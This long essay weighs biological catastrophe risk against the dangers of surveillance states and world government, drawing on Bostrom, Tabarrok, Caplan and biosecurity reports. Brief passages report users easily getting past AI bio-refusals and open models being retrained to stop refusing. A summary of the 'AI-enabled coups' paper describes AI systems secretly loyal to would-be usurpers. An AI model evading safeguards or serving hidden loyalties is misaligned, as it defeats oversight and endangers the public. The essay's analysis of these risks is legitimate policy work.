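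Restraint has unusually good prospects in the case of mirror bacteria. Making one would take years of expensive work by rare specialists, several of whom have already promised not to do it. It would have no obvious commercial use, and an army would struggle to target it. If funders refuse to pay for the work, the number of people able to make one may stay at zero for a long time. No police force could provide as much safety if a million people were able to do it. But if the tools improve until a small team can make one unaided, the agreement will have the same gap as voluntary screening.

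The case of He Jiankui shows how scientific restraint can fail. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with gene-edited babies until the risks were better understood. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had created two. Several scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, which may discourage imitators but came too late to prevent the experiment.

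### AI companies and open models

AI companies set their own limits on the help their models give with biology. Anthropic introduced stricter limits with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that such models would help a beginner make a weapon. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs scan questions and answers and block those that look like work on biological weapons. OpenAI introduced similar monitoring that summer and can suspend users who repeatedly make such requests. These filters sometimes block legitimate biologists too, so both companies exempt some vetted researchers.

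The limits are real, but most of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting past them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different kind of safeguard that Google DeepMind is working on, called SynthID Bio. It puts a hidden mark in proteins designed by an AI model, without spoiling their function, so that a DNA maker could recognise them. It is only a proof of concept so far, and it can't mark proteins from tools that don't use it.

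Openly released models are a bigger problem. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy on their own computer without monitoring. They can also train the copy further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't take it back. Evo 2's developers therefore left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an open genome model. Before OpenAI released an open model in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as possible and judged that even this copy fell short of its high-risk class.

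These were responsible decisions, but each covered only one model. If another developer releases a model that can do what the others withhold, anyone who can run it can get that help despite the others' filters. Private limits on AI therefore delay access only until an open model catches up. This may be one reason the heads of AI companies want a law on DNA screening, since a customer with a very good AI adviser still has to obtain the DNA. They also give up little by asking for rules on another industry.

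### Surviving a release

All these safeguards aim to prevent an attack. Vaccines, masks, clean air and early detection would reduce the harm if one happened anyway. If these defences worked well enough, the case for the state would lose an important premise, that somebody has to stop every attacker.

Imperfect defences can stop an epidemic. If each infected person infects R others on average, the epidemic shrinks once people prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. That is two thirds for R = 3 and 90 per cent for R = 10. Several weak measures can achieve this together. If masks halved transmission and cleaner air halved what was left, R would fall from 3 to 0.75 and the outbreak would die out. The measures don't have to reach every careless person, because the chains of infection that the remaining few start will mostly die out too.

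Each defence has its own limits:

- **Masks.** An N95 mask filters at least 95 per cent of test particles, though a poor fit lets in more. Reusable rubber respirators seal better and last for years, so a country could store them for the people who keep food, water and power running.
- **Clean air.** Filters and ventilation remove germs that float in the air, and certain ultraviolet lamps can kill them in occupied rooms. The lamps work well in laboratory tests, but there is much less evidence from ordinary buildings. None of this helps against germs that spread by touch or in food.
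- **Early detection.** Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage and look for sequences that are spreading. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 30 days sooner means finding it when it is about a thousand times smaller. Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* adds that genetic forensics could help show whether someone engineered a virus.
- **Vaccines.** In January 2020 the company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days, but American regulators authorised it only eleven months later. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. IFP notes that low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

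Masks and filters have to hold back an outbreak until there is a vaccine, and people must have them before the outbreak starts. They would be least useful against a disease that spread unnoticed, as HIV did for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981.

### Whether every danger has an antidote

In his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses defences like these to argue against Bostrom. He accepts that the urn of inventions may contain black balls, but argues that it also contains antidotes, such as vaccines against engineered viruses. Drawing slowly lowers the chance of finding an antidote in time, so slowing progress could be more dangerous than speeding it up. He also thinks a state that watched everyone would do more harm than good. He would let individuals, whose mistakes other people can correct, choose which technologies to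 develop.

One of Tabarrok's readers replied that a defence still has to be put in place after it is discovered. It may then have to work everywhere and all the time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok had given the example of a technology that lets small groups alter a planet's atmosphere, which would matter less once people lived on many planets. His critic pointed out that even if this technology and the means to settle other planets arrived on the same day, somebody could ruin the Earth long before the first colony could support itself.

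Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and its antidote in 30, and distributing the antidote takes another five. People are then unprotected for 15 years. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 14 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the technology would arrive in year 10 and the antidote in year 15. Distribution would still take five years, so people would be unprotected for 10 years and the risk would be just under 10 per cent. Tabarrok is therefore right that speed can help, but speeding up only the antidote would help more. If it arrived in year 20, at the same time as the technology, people would be unprotected for five years and the risk would be about 5 per cent.

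Tabarrok answered that whether defence wins depends on relative cost. If a virus costs $5 per infection, an antidote might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He was also willing to define an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to cancel the danger if both appear together. That makes his argument true by definition but leaves open whether any given danger has an antidote. The prices are also misleading, because a contagious virus spreads at no further cost to the attacker, who pays only for the first few infections, while the defenders may have to pay for eight billion doses.

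Huemer is therefore probably right that destruction is cheaper than protection in the case of plagues, but this matters less than he thinks. His example was the Cold War, in which two superpowers of roughly similar wealth tried to outspend each other, so the ratio of costs could decide the outcome. A lone attacker with $100,000 faces a world that produces more than $100 trillion a year. Eight billion vaccine doses at Tabarrok's price would cost $8 billion, and respirators at $30 each for a tenth of humanity would cost $24 billion, less than 1 per cent of a year's global military spending. Defence can be worth buying even when it costs far more than an attack, because a pandemic can cost much more than either. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion in lost output by 2024.

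The harder objection is that defences may come too late. Bostrom points out that a blogger could explain how to misuse a discovery within weeks, while protection takes years to build. This applies to masks and air filters as much as to police. He supports speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but sees this as a partial remedy, because nobody can foresee every danger and some may have no affordable defence. IFP regards vaccines and protective equipment as the long-term solution and wants DNA screening mainly as a stopgap until people have them.

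Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the same idea into a political programme. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He thinks people can live freely with little central control where defence is easier than attack, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example. If technology favours attackers, he argues, people will accept a powerful protector, which may then become the danger. He therefore wants to speed up the development of tools that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filters, better vaccines and open systems for spotting outbreaks.

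Buterin's proposal is a better answer to Bostrom than Tabarrok's general faith in progress, because it identifies which research to speed up. It also doesn't require people to trust their neighbours or their government. But he can't promise that the research will produce defences in time. In January 2025, he suggested that the world might need a way to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if liability rules for AI were not enough. Buterin supports decentralised defence, but this emergency measure would need governments to cooperate.

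### Who pays

Physical defences suit a stateless society better than policing does. A mask protects the person who buys it, and an employer who cleans the air in an office has fewer staff off sick with ordinary flu, so both have a reason to pay without being forced. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection that any building owner can adopt. There is less incentive to pay for early detection, because a city that tests its sewage can warn the whole world but gets only a small part of the benefit.

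For now, governments pay most of the large bills. The United States spent roughly $18 billion on speeding up Covid vaccines and treatments, much of it on orders placed before anyone knew whether the products would work. CEPI, an international fund for new vaccines, gets most of its money from governments and some from the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) promises a new British approach to disease surveillance. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), Harvard's plan for the United States, also covers detection, emergency response and the financing of disease monitoring.

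Private donors fill some of the gaps. They have paid for free DNA screening tools, and Buterin's fund Balvi, which began with about $100 million, has supported research on vaccines and air cleaning. These efforts are small relative to the problem. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full time on DNA synthesis security, and none on securing benchtop machines.

Governments are not dependable customers either. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had barely replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had been the fastest to develop in 2020. Foundations, employers and families are free to buy masks themselves, but few do so before they can see the danger, and by then shops have usually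 run out.

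## The danger from a state strong enough to prevent everything

Vaccines and masks may come too late, and suppliers who screen their customers still miss some dangerous orders. If almost anyone could make a weapon that killed billions, somebody would have to catch nearly every attacker beforehand. Bostrom describes what a state would need in order to do that.

### The High-tech Panopticon

He calls his sketch the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where one unseen guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It uploads video and sound all day, and AI programs analyse the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. Suspicious recordings go to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes. A "freedom officer" there can ask the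 wearer to explain or to show a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not protect anyone's messages, because the cameras would record them on the screen.

Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. People and software monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that rulers could use such a system for other purposes.

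His figure of $140 a person per year is an example, not an estimate. If the cost fell that far, he says, watching everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. At that price, he thinks the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Bostrom also warns that despots could protect themselves from rebellion and that a majority could impose its beliefs on people who now find refuge in anonymity. He adds that people who knew everything they did was recorded might stop saying anything provocative.

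The tags would show the man growing a pathogen in his basement, which would solve one problem that private insurers could not. But a camera can't show what someone intends, so the system would also have to raise the alarm about legitimate vaccine research.

### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

When plotters are very rare, a screening system can be right about 99.9 per cent of the population and still flag almost only innocent people. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is plotting an attack, which makes 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. If the system flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it finds 7,920 plotters and flags about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter.

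It also misses 80 plotters, which is far too many if each of them can start a plague that kills billions.

In his "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio matches another policy he mentions, locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. A flagged person in the example has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so the system would have to make a tenth as many false alarms to meet even that standard. It would still imprison about 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom's guess about what frightened people would accept is believable, but he doesn't say they would be right to accept it.

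A flag need not lead to prison. If officers review every case and clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the plotters, the number of innocent suspects for each plotter falls from 1,000 to about ten, but the number of plotters who escape doubles to about 160. The example assumes that the system checks each person only once. If it wrongly flagged a different random 0.1 per cent of innocent people every day, it would flag almost a third of them at least once a year.

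Watching fewer people would help more. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list "of heightened concern" might have to wear the tags. If the list consisted of a million trained biologists, and plotters were no more common among them than among other people, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each plotter, but the system would flag about 1,000 innocent people instead of eight million. The list works only as long as nobody outside it can make the weapon. Bostrom also suggests that the police could keep people they only weakly suspect away from dangerous equipment instead of jailing them.

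### Whether the state would do its job

Maxwell Tabarrok, who defended technological progress against Bostrom, thinks the Panopticon would be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes. He applies to governments a worry about AI called instrumental convergence. Whatever a powerful system's goal is, it has a reason to stay in power, because otherwise it can't achieve that goal. So even a government that sincerely wanted to prevent plagues would crush dissent, look for scapegoats and hold back harmless inventions that might make new groups rich enough to challenge it. Tabarrok expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resist such a state, and executing that many people would meet Bostrom's own definition of the devastation of civilisation.

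One of his readers replied that a state with such powerful technology wouldn't need to execute dissenters, because they would be no threat to it. History gives this some support. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that after Stalin's death, the Soviet government kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The massacre Tabarrok describes is therefore possible under such a regime but not necessary. The reply still offers little comfort to anyone who worries about losing their freedom.

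Tabarrok also objects that a state like this would look for new weapons and other destructive technologies itself while forbidding everyone else to do so. It would need superior arms to subdue other countries and AI to run the cameras. This seems right for one powerful state among many, but it is less convincing for a secure world government, because governments have built such weapons partly out of fear of one another. Even so, Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case some country tried to rearm.

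He also doubts that the state would use its powers for their official purpose. Almost every country pays farm subsidies that economists have criticised for centuries, because a small, well-organised group benefits from them. A government able to prevent a catastrophe may likewise have other priorities. The comparison is weak, though, because hardly any group would lobby against preventing a plague, and rulers would be at risk from one too.

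Caplan gives a better reason for doubt, which is that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news because warning of a disaster can look disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, yet his regime built an atomic bomb very quickly once he made it the priority. Caplan concludes that such governments are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Preventing a secret attack depends mostly on noticing it, and these governments are weak at that. Cameras would help somewhat, but if a germ came from the government's own laboratory, an official would still have to dare to report it.

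Tabarrok wrote that, for Bostrom, even a small chance of a vulnerable world requires constant surveillance of everybody. Several readers objected that Bostrom does not hold this position, and they were right. Bostrom says only that the chance is a reason for more surveillance, and that this reason grows with the chance and may be outweighed by others. Ćirković also thinks that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only as the threat does. Tabarrok admitted that his wording had been sloppy, but pointed out that Bostrom wrote in his summary for policymakers that a general defence against such inventions would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The readers did not refute Tabarrok's main argument that the system would do more harm than good even if the threat were real.

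Bostrom adds that his argument supports only a power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. But surveillance that can detect someone making a pathogen can also detect someone printing a protest leaflet, so only laws and institutions could keep the power that narrow. Britain passed a law in 2000 that regulated covert surveillance by public bodies. In 2008 the council in Poole used it to follow a family for about three weeks, because officials suspected them of lying about their address to get a child into a school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that this was unlawful. So officials do stretch such powers, and independent courts can sometimes stop them.

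### How long a tyranny could last

People might risk creating a powerful state partly because bad governments usually fall in the end. Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether their opponents were lucky. It took a world war to remove the Nazis. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved.

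According to Caplan, totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended through succession, when new leaders no longer thought the old policies were worth the sacrifices. Many senior officials had lost faith in the system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but then it would fall behind its rivals. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no other country to compare theirs with, and the economy could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

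Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian state has come close to that kind of dominance, but says AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons may soon make it possible.

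By Caplan's numbers, merging all countries into one would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. Even if that is right, a world government could be worth having if it removed enough risk of extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 0.03 per cent adds up to about 25 per cent over a thousand years, so if lasting tyranny and extinction are equally bad, a world government would be worth having only if it removed more yearly risk than that. Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would raise the threshold. He accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but thinks people have usually exaggerated the dangers that seemed to call for drastic action.

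One of Tabarrok's critics suggested that the world might need strong surveillance only during an unusually dangerous period, until better defences were available. Tabarrok answered that nobody has explained how to make a government with such powers step down. The United States offers an example of the difficulty. After September 2001, Congress gave the FBI wider powers to demand business records, which were supposed to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing them, and they lapsed only in 2020, even though the country is a democracy where opponents could campaign freely against them.

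Bostrom considers building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that a network of cameras in people's homes would be difficult to dismantle and a powerful tool in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a system built carefully in a calm period might keep a government from rushing to build a worse one in a panic. He would also require several independent bodies to give permission before the system could operate. That would protect against one corrupt agency, but much less against a coup that captured all of them.

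### Making new enemies

Ćirković thinks that totalitarianism creates some of the people willing to destroy civilisation, and he warns of a vicious circle. Closer surveillance would push governments towards totalitarianism and so radicalise more people, which would seem to justify even closer surveillance. He recommends that governments try to limit totalitarian movements and win back radicalised people.

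Repression would defeat the purpose of surveillance only if it created many more plotters. If there are 8,000 plotters and ordinary police work stops 90 per cent of them, 800 get through. If total surveillance stops 99 per cent but repression doubles the number of plotters, only 160 get through. The number of plotters would have to rise tenfold for as many to get through as under ordinary policing. This seems unlikely, especially since most victims of a tyranny want to overthrow it rather than kill everyone, and Ćirković's main illustration comes from a novel.

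His argument is more persuasive if the extra surveillance catches only a slightly larger share of plotters. If the share rose from 90 to 95 per cent, a doubling in the number of plotters would cancel the benefit. The surveillance might also radicalise some of the officials who ran the system and knew its blind spots.

### Governments that need fewer people

Bostrom's monitoring stations would employ many people, and any of them could refuse an order. Such refusals have often limited what dictators can do. On the night of 9 November 1989, an East German border officer, Harald Jäger, opened his crossing in the Berlin Wall to the crowd without orders from his superiors.

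Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out their policies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this limit by doing that work. A small group or even one person might then seize power, including in an established democracy. The people most likely to try this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They might also have AI systems secretly loyal to them, or sole access to AI with superhuman skill in planning, persuasion and hacking. The scenario assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields.

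A state with a High-tech Panopticon would already have much of what the plotters needed. It would know where everyone was and what they were saying, and would have drones to send after them. As the AI got better at judging the recordings, the state would need fewer officers, so there would be fewer people who could refuse its orders.

To reduce this danger, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies have enforceable rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to their most advanced models. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures seem sensible with or without a surveillance state, but they depend on someone outside the government who is strong enough to insist on them.

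Another possible check is to monitor the officials themselves, which Huemer considers especially important if everyone has to be monitored. Bostrom also suggests that ordinary citizens could check the officers' work. The system would send each suspicious recording, without names, to 100 people chosen at random, and the police would learn who was in it only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. That would make it harder for an officer to target a personal enemy. But eight million false alarms would require about 800 million viewings, and whoever controlled the software would still choose what the citizens saw.

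Watching officials could also help a totalitarian regime survive. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make such a regime last longer, because the real threat to it is secret sceptics in the ruling party. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Communist Party and then started reforms that got out of control. If every official had worn a recorder for thirty years, the party might have noticed his doubts and chosen someone else. Recordings would make officials accountable if independent courts and journalists could see them, but would help keep the ruler in power if only the ruler could.

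### From one state to a world state

Even if every country solved all these problems within its borders, governments would still have mass-casualty weapons and no authority above them. If individuals with such weapons need a state to restrain them, by the same reasoning states with such weapons seem to need a world state.

But the argument for a state is weaker when applied to a world state. It rests on the few people, among the millions who might be able to attack, whom no threat can deter. There are only about 200 states, nine of them with nuclear weapons, so if such people are one in a million, one is unlikely to lead a nuclear state. Leaders also usually want to survive, and they have cities that an enemy can hit in return, so threats work on them. This argument makes a world state necessary only if technology gives ordinary, self-interested leaders a reason to attack.

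Bostrom calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, which exists when powerful actors can devastate civilisation and, under today's weak global governance, have an incentive to do so. His example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could wreck other missiles over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first would then destroy the other side and survive almost unharmed.

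If a leader thinks starting a war would be a tenth as bad as suffering a surprise attack, striking first looks better once the leader believes the chance of an enemy attack is above 10 per cent. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, which makes both more afraid. If both can retaliate, however, starting a war is about as bad as suffering an attack, so there is little reason to start one.

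This danger is more realistic than the hypothetical bomb made from glass and batteries. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet who said that, for a time during the Cold War, the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Better sensors, drones and AI are now making smaller nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Scholars disagree about how lucky the world has been to avoid nuclear war so far. One estimate Bostrom cites puts the chance of getting through the Cold War without one below 50 per cent, whereas the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was always very low.

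Stronger policing at home might stop terrorists, but it would not prevent wars between states, and Bostrom admits that it might make them more likely. The bloodiest of these wars depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance might help verify disarmament treaties, but he finds it equally plausible that its overall effect would be harmful unless states also had a reliable way to settle their disputes.

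Bostrom's remedy is effective global governance. A world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It would not have to be democratic or even entirely legitimate to do this. In theory, Bostrom says, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Creating such a state could itself be dangerous. In their chapter on nanotechnology in the book Bostrom and Ćirković edited, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder imagine a cheap and easily hidden way of making weapons that gives a decisive advantage to the first country to develop it. That country might attack immediately to stop its rivals from catching up, and the result could be a catastrophic war or a global dictator. Caplan disagrees because he thinks modern communications would spread a breakthrough too quickly for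 one country to reorder the world. He expects a world government to begin democratically, if it begins at all, and worries about what it might become later.

### A single point of failure

Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end permanently, because the rulers could forbid any experiment that might show people a better way to live.

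The risk of universal tyranny is the reverse of the weakest-link problem. If 200 states each have a 1 per cent chance of letting a catastrophic attacker through, at least one will probably fail, as the earlier calculation showed. But if each also has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, there is practically no chance that all of them will. A single world government with the same failure rates would have a 1 per cent chance of each kind of failure. Having many governments therefore protects people against universal tyranny but not against a plague that can cross every border. The chances of tyranny are not fully independent, because tyrannies sometimes conquer their neighbours, but this reduces the advantage of having many governments without removing it.

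People can also escape a bad government if there is another to move to. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government, and that voters would know even less about what it did than they know about their own governments. Somin supports globalisation and is not a nationalist, but he thinks the world can solve its problems without a common government.

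In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom offered one defense of stronger global governance, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. This could be true if some country is otherwise likely to conquer the rest. Caplan replied that a democratic world government might still turn totalitarian later, with no free countries left outside it.

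The other answer is that the authority could control only a few kinds of weapons and leave everything else to national governments, as Einstein proposed. Countries would still differ in most of the ways they do now, and people could still flee from one to another. But an authority that only inspects, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, can't force a country to give up its weapons, and one strong enough to do so could probably take other powers as well. Such a narrow mandate also wouldn't deal with Bostrom's contagious germ, because stopping it would require the authority to make every country watch its own people. He describes a state that refused, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, as a delinquent member of the international community.

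In 1689 John Locke made a similar objection to absolute monarchy. He thought it foolish for people to protect themselves from polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of a lion. Nobody stands above a world government, so only restraints within it, such as elections, courts and rival agencies, could keep it in check. If those can control a body with most of the world's weapons, similar restraints might work between separate states, as Deudney hopes. A defender of world government can reply that a common authority could arrest a rogue general, whereas separate states might have to fight a war to stop one. This is a real advantage, but only if the police are not under the command of the people they need to arrest.

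## How the two arguments weigh against each other

Accepting a powerful state, Locke's lion, as protection against dangerous individuals, his foxes, is unwise if there are only a few such individuals, but it might be wise if there were millions. One of Huemer's readers argued that governments themselves threaten humanity's survival, and Huemer replied, "We need a solution to all the existential risks!" The reader answered that there might not be a good solution, and that a strong state could be worse than nothing. If so, the sensible aim is to minimize the combined danger from states and individuals.

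*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) compares institutions in this way, describing a "basic tradeoff between the costs of disorder and those of dictatorship". Disorder here means the harm that private people do to one another, and dictatorship means the harm that the state and its officials do. As a society moves from private arrangements towards courts, regulators and state ownership, harm from disorder falls and harm from dictatorship rises. The best institution is the one with the least total harm, and it differs between societies.

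### An example with invented numbers

As before, N people are able to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a yearly chance p of succeeding if nobody interferes. A state stops a share s of those attacks, but it also has a yearly chance g of causing a catastrophe itself, through war, an accident or mass murder. If these risks are small, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about N × p × (1 − s) + g. A stronger state raises s and may also raise g.

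All the numbers in this example are invented. Each able person has a one-in-a-million chance of success per year. An ordinary state stops 90 per cent of attempts and adds a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. A surveillance state stops 99.9 per cent and adds 2 per cent.

| People able to attack | No state | Ordinary state | Surveillance state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
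| 10 million | nearly 100% | 63% | 3% |

The best option is different in every row. The ordinary state becomes safer than no state at about 5,600 able people, and the surveillance state becomes safer than the ordinary one at about 150,000. These thresholds depend on the other guesses. If each person's chance were one in ten million, both thresholds would be ten times as high. If the ordinary state added only 0.05 per cent a year to the risk, it would become safer than no state at about 560 able people.

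So two people can agree on every principle and still disagree about the state because they assume different numbers. The ordinary state is best across a roughly 27-fold range in the number of able people, and real forecasts differ by about as much. Clancy compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record at short-term predictions. He estimates that the specialists' forecasts of biological catastrophe imply a yearly death rate 20 times as high as the superforecasters' and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high.

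Even the best option, the surveillance state, may not be safe. If ten million people are able to cause a catastrophe, its annual risk of 3 per cent adds up to a 78 per cent chance of catastrophe within fifty years, so choosing the right kind of state would not be enough.

### How the example compares with real forecasts

Clancy treats the 2022 forecasting tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2050, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1.5 per cent among superforecasters and 8 per cent among specialists, or roughly 0.06 and 0.36 per cent a year after allowing for their forecasts up to 2030.

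Those forecasts are for a world that has governments. Suppose that governments stop nine attempts in ten, as in the example, and that every such pathogen would come from a private attacker. If no attempts were stopped, the yearly risk would then be about 0.6 per cent by the superforecasters' figures and 3.6 per cent by the specialists'. In the example, an ordinary state becomes worth its own danger when this risk reaches about 0.56 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate is therefore roughly at the threshold, and the specialists' is well above it.

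This does not show that the threshold exists, because the nine-in-ten figure and the figure for the state's own risk are both invented. The forecasts also cover accidents and government weapons, so the risk from private attackers alone must be lower than they indicate. Still, it suggests that on the more cautious forecasts, the case for even an ordinary state is more evenly balanced than most people would assume.

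An older method gives a lower figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) extrapolates from past terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons, where attacks that kill ten times as many people are about three times rarer. Assuming one attack a year, an attack that killed more than five billion people would happen about once in 70,000 years, and one that killed 80 million about once in 9,000 years, a chance of about 0.01 per cent a year. But nearly all the attackers in the data lacked the skill to kill many people, so the rule can't be used to predict what happens once attackers have that skill.

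The number of people able to cause a catastrophe is also hard to estimate. In *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2025, the bioethicist Nir Eyal cites an estimate that tens of thousands of people will be able to operate machinery that can create new variants of pathogens. In the table, tens of thousands would favour an ordinary state. But someone who can operate the machinery may still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

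### What the model leaves out

The "no state" column describes a world in which every state disappears at once. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 able people and 200 equally dangerous states, and one of those states dissolves itself. The danger from states falls by only 0.0025 of a percentage point. If would-be attackers can all move to the territory where nobody will stop them, the danger from individuals rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, and the total rises from about 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. A country can therefore make the world more dangerous by abolishing its government, even when the world would be safer if every country did the same. Abolishing a nuclear superpower would remove much more of the danger from states, but somebody would still have to look after its warheads.

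The model also holds a state's danger fixed, although that danger depends on who can give which orders. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point had all three briefcases that controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. According to FJehn, the US president has four key advisers on a nuclear strike but does not need the consent of any of them. Requiring a second person's consent could lower this danger without weakening the police.

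FJehn also describes a proposal by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann to keep malevolent people out of power. They want research on how to detect traits like psychopathy and sadism in people who seek high office, which FJehn compares to screening staff in high-security laboratories. The proposal is reasonable, since a few such leaders have done enormous harm. But nobody has shown that a test would work on politicians who know how to pass it, and whoever ran the test would have considerable power.

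Vaccines, masks and clean air make each attack less likely to become a catastrophe. If they cut that chance to a tenth, the yearly risk of catastrophe with ten million people capable of an attack would be 63 per cent with no state, 10 per cent with an ordinary state and about 2 per cent with a surveillance state. These defences would also reduce the harm from germs that escape from government laboratories, but they would do nothing about nuclear war or tyranny.

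The comparison also simplifies by treating every catastrophe as equally bad. A private attack might kill a hundred million people and end there, while a tyranny might last for centuries. If the average catastrophe caused by a state were ten times as bad as one caused by an individual, both thresholds would rise roughly tenfold. They would fall if private attackers were more likely to kill everyone, which is the outcome Huemer worries about most.

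Finally, the two risks are linked. Government laboratories train people who may misuse their skills, so a state can increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties. If Ćirković is right that repression radicalises people, a surveillance state also increases the number willing to do so. He hopes that many of them could be won back, because someone who came to hate the world by opposing a tyranny probably had decent motives at first. He presents this as an intuition that needs research.

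### What each side has to assume

Huemer's argument works only if the danger is roughly as great as in the bottom row of the table, and not much greater. If everyone could destroy the species and one person in a billion wanted to, there would be eight attackers, and a state that stopped 99.9 per cent of such attempts would keep the risk from them below 1 per cent a year. If instead each of eight billion people had the table's one-in-a-million chance, about 8,000 attacks would succeed every year without a state, and about eight would succeed under total surveillance. No state in the table would help against a danger that great.

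Bostrom's argument can hold even if it is uncertain that the world is vulnerable. Suppose a discovery may suddenly enable ten million people to attack, and that otherwise the number stays at 1,000. Suppose also that a surveillance state takes so long to build that it must be in place before the discovery. With the table's figures, building one gives the lower average risk if the chance of that discovery is above about 2.4 per cent. Someone who thinks a vulnerable world unlikely could therefore still take the case for surveillance seriously.

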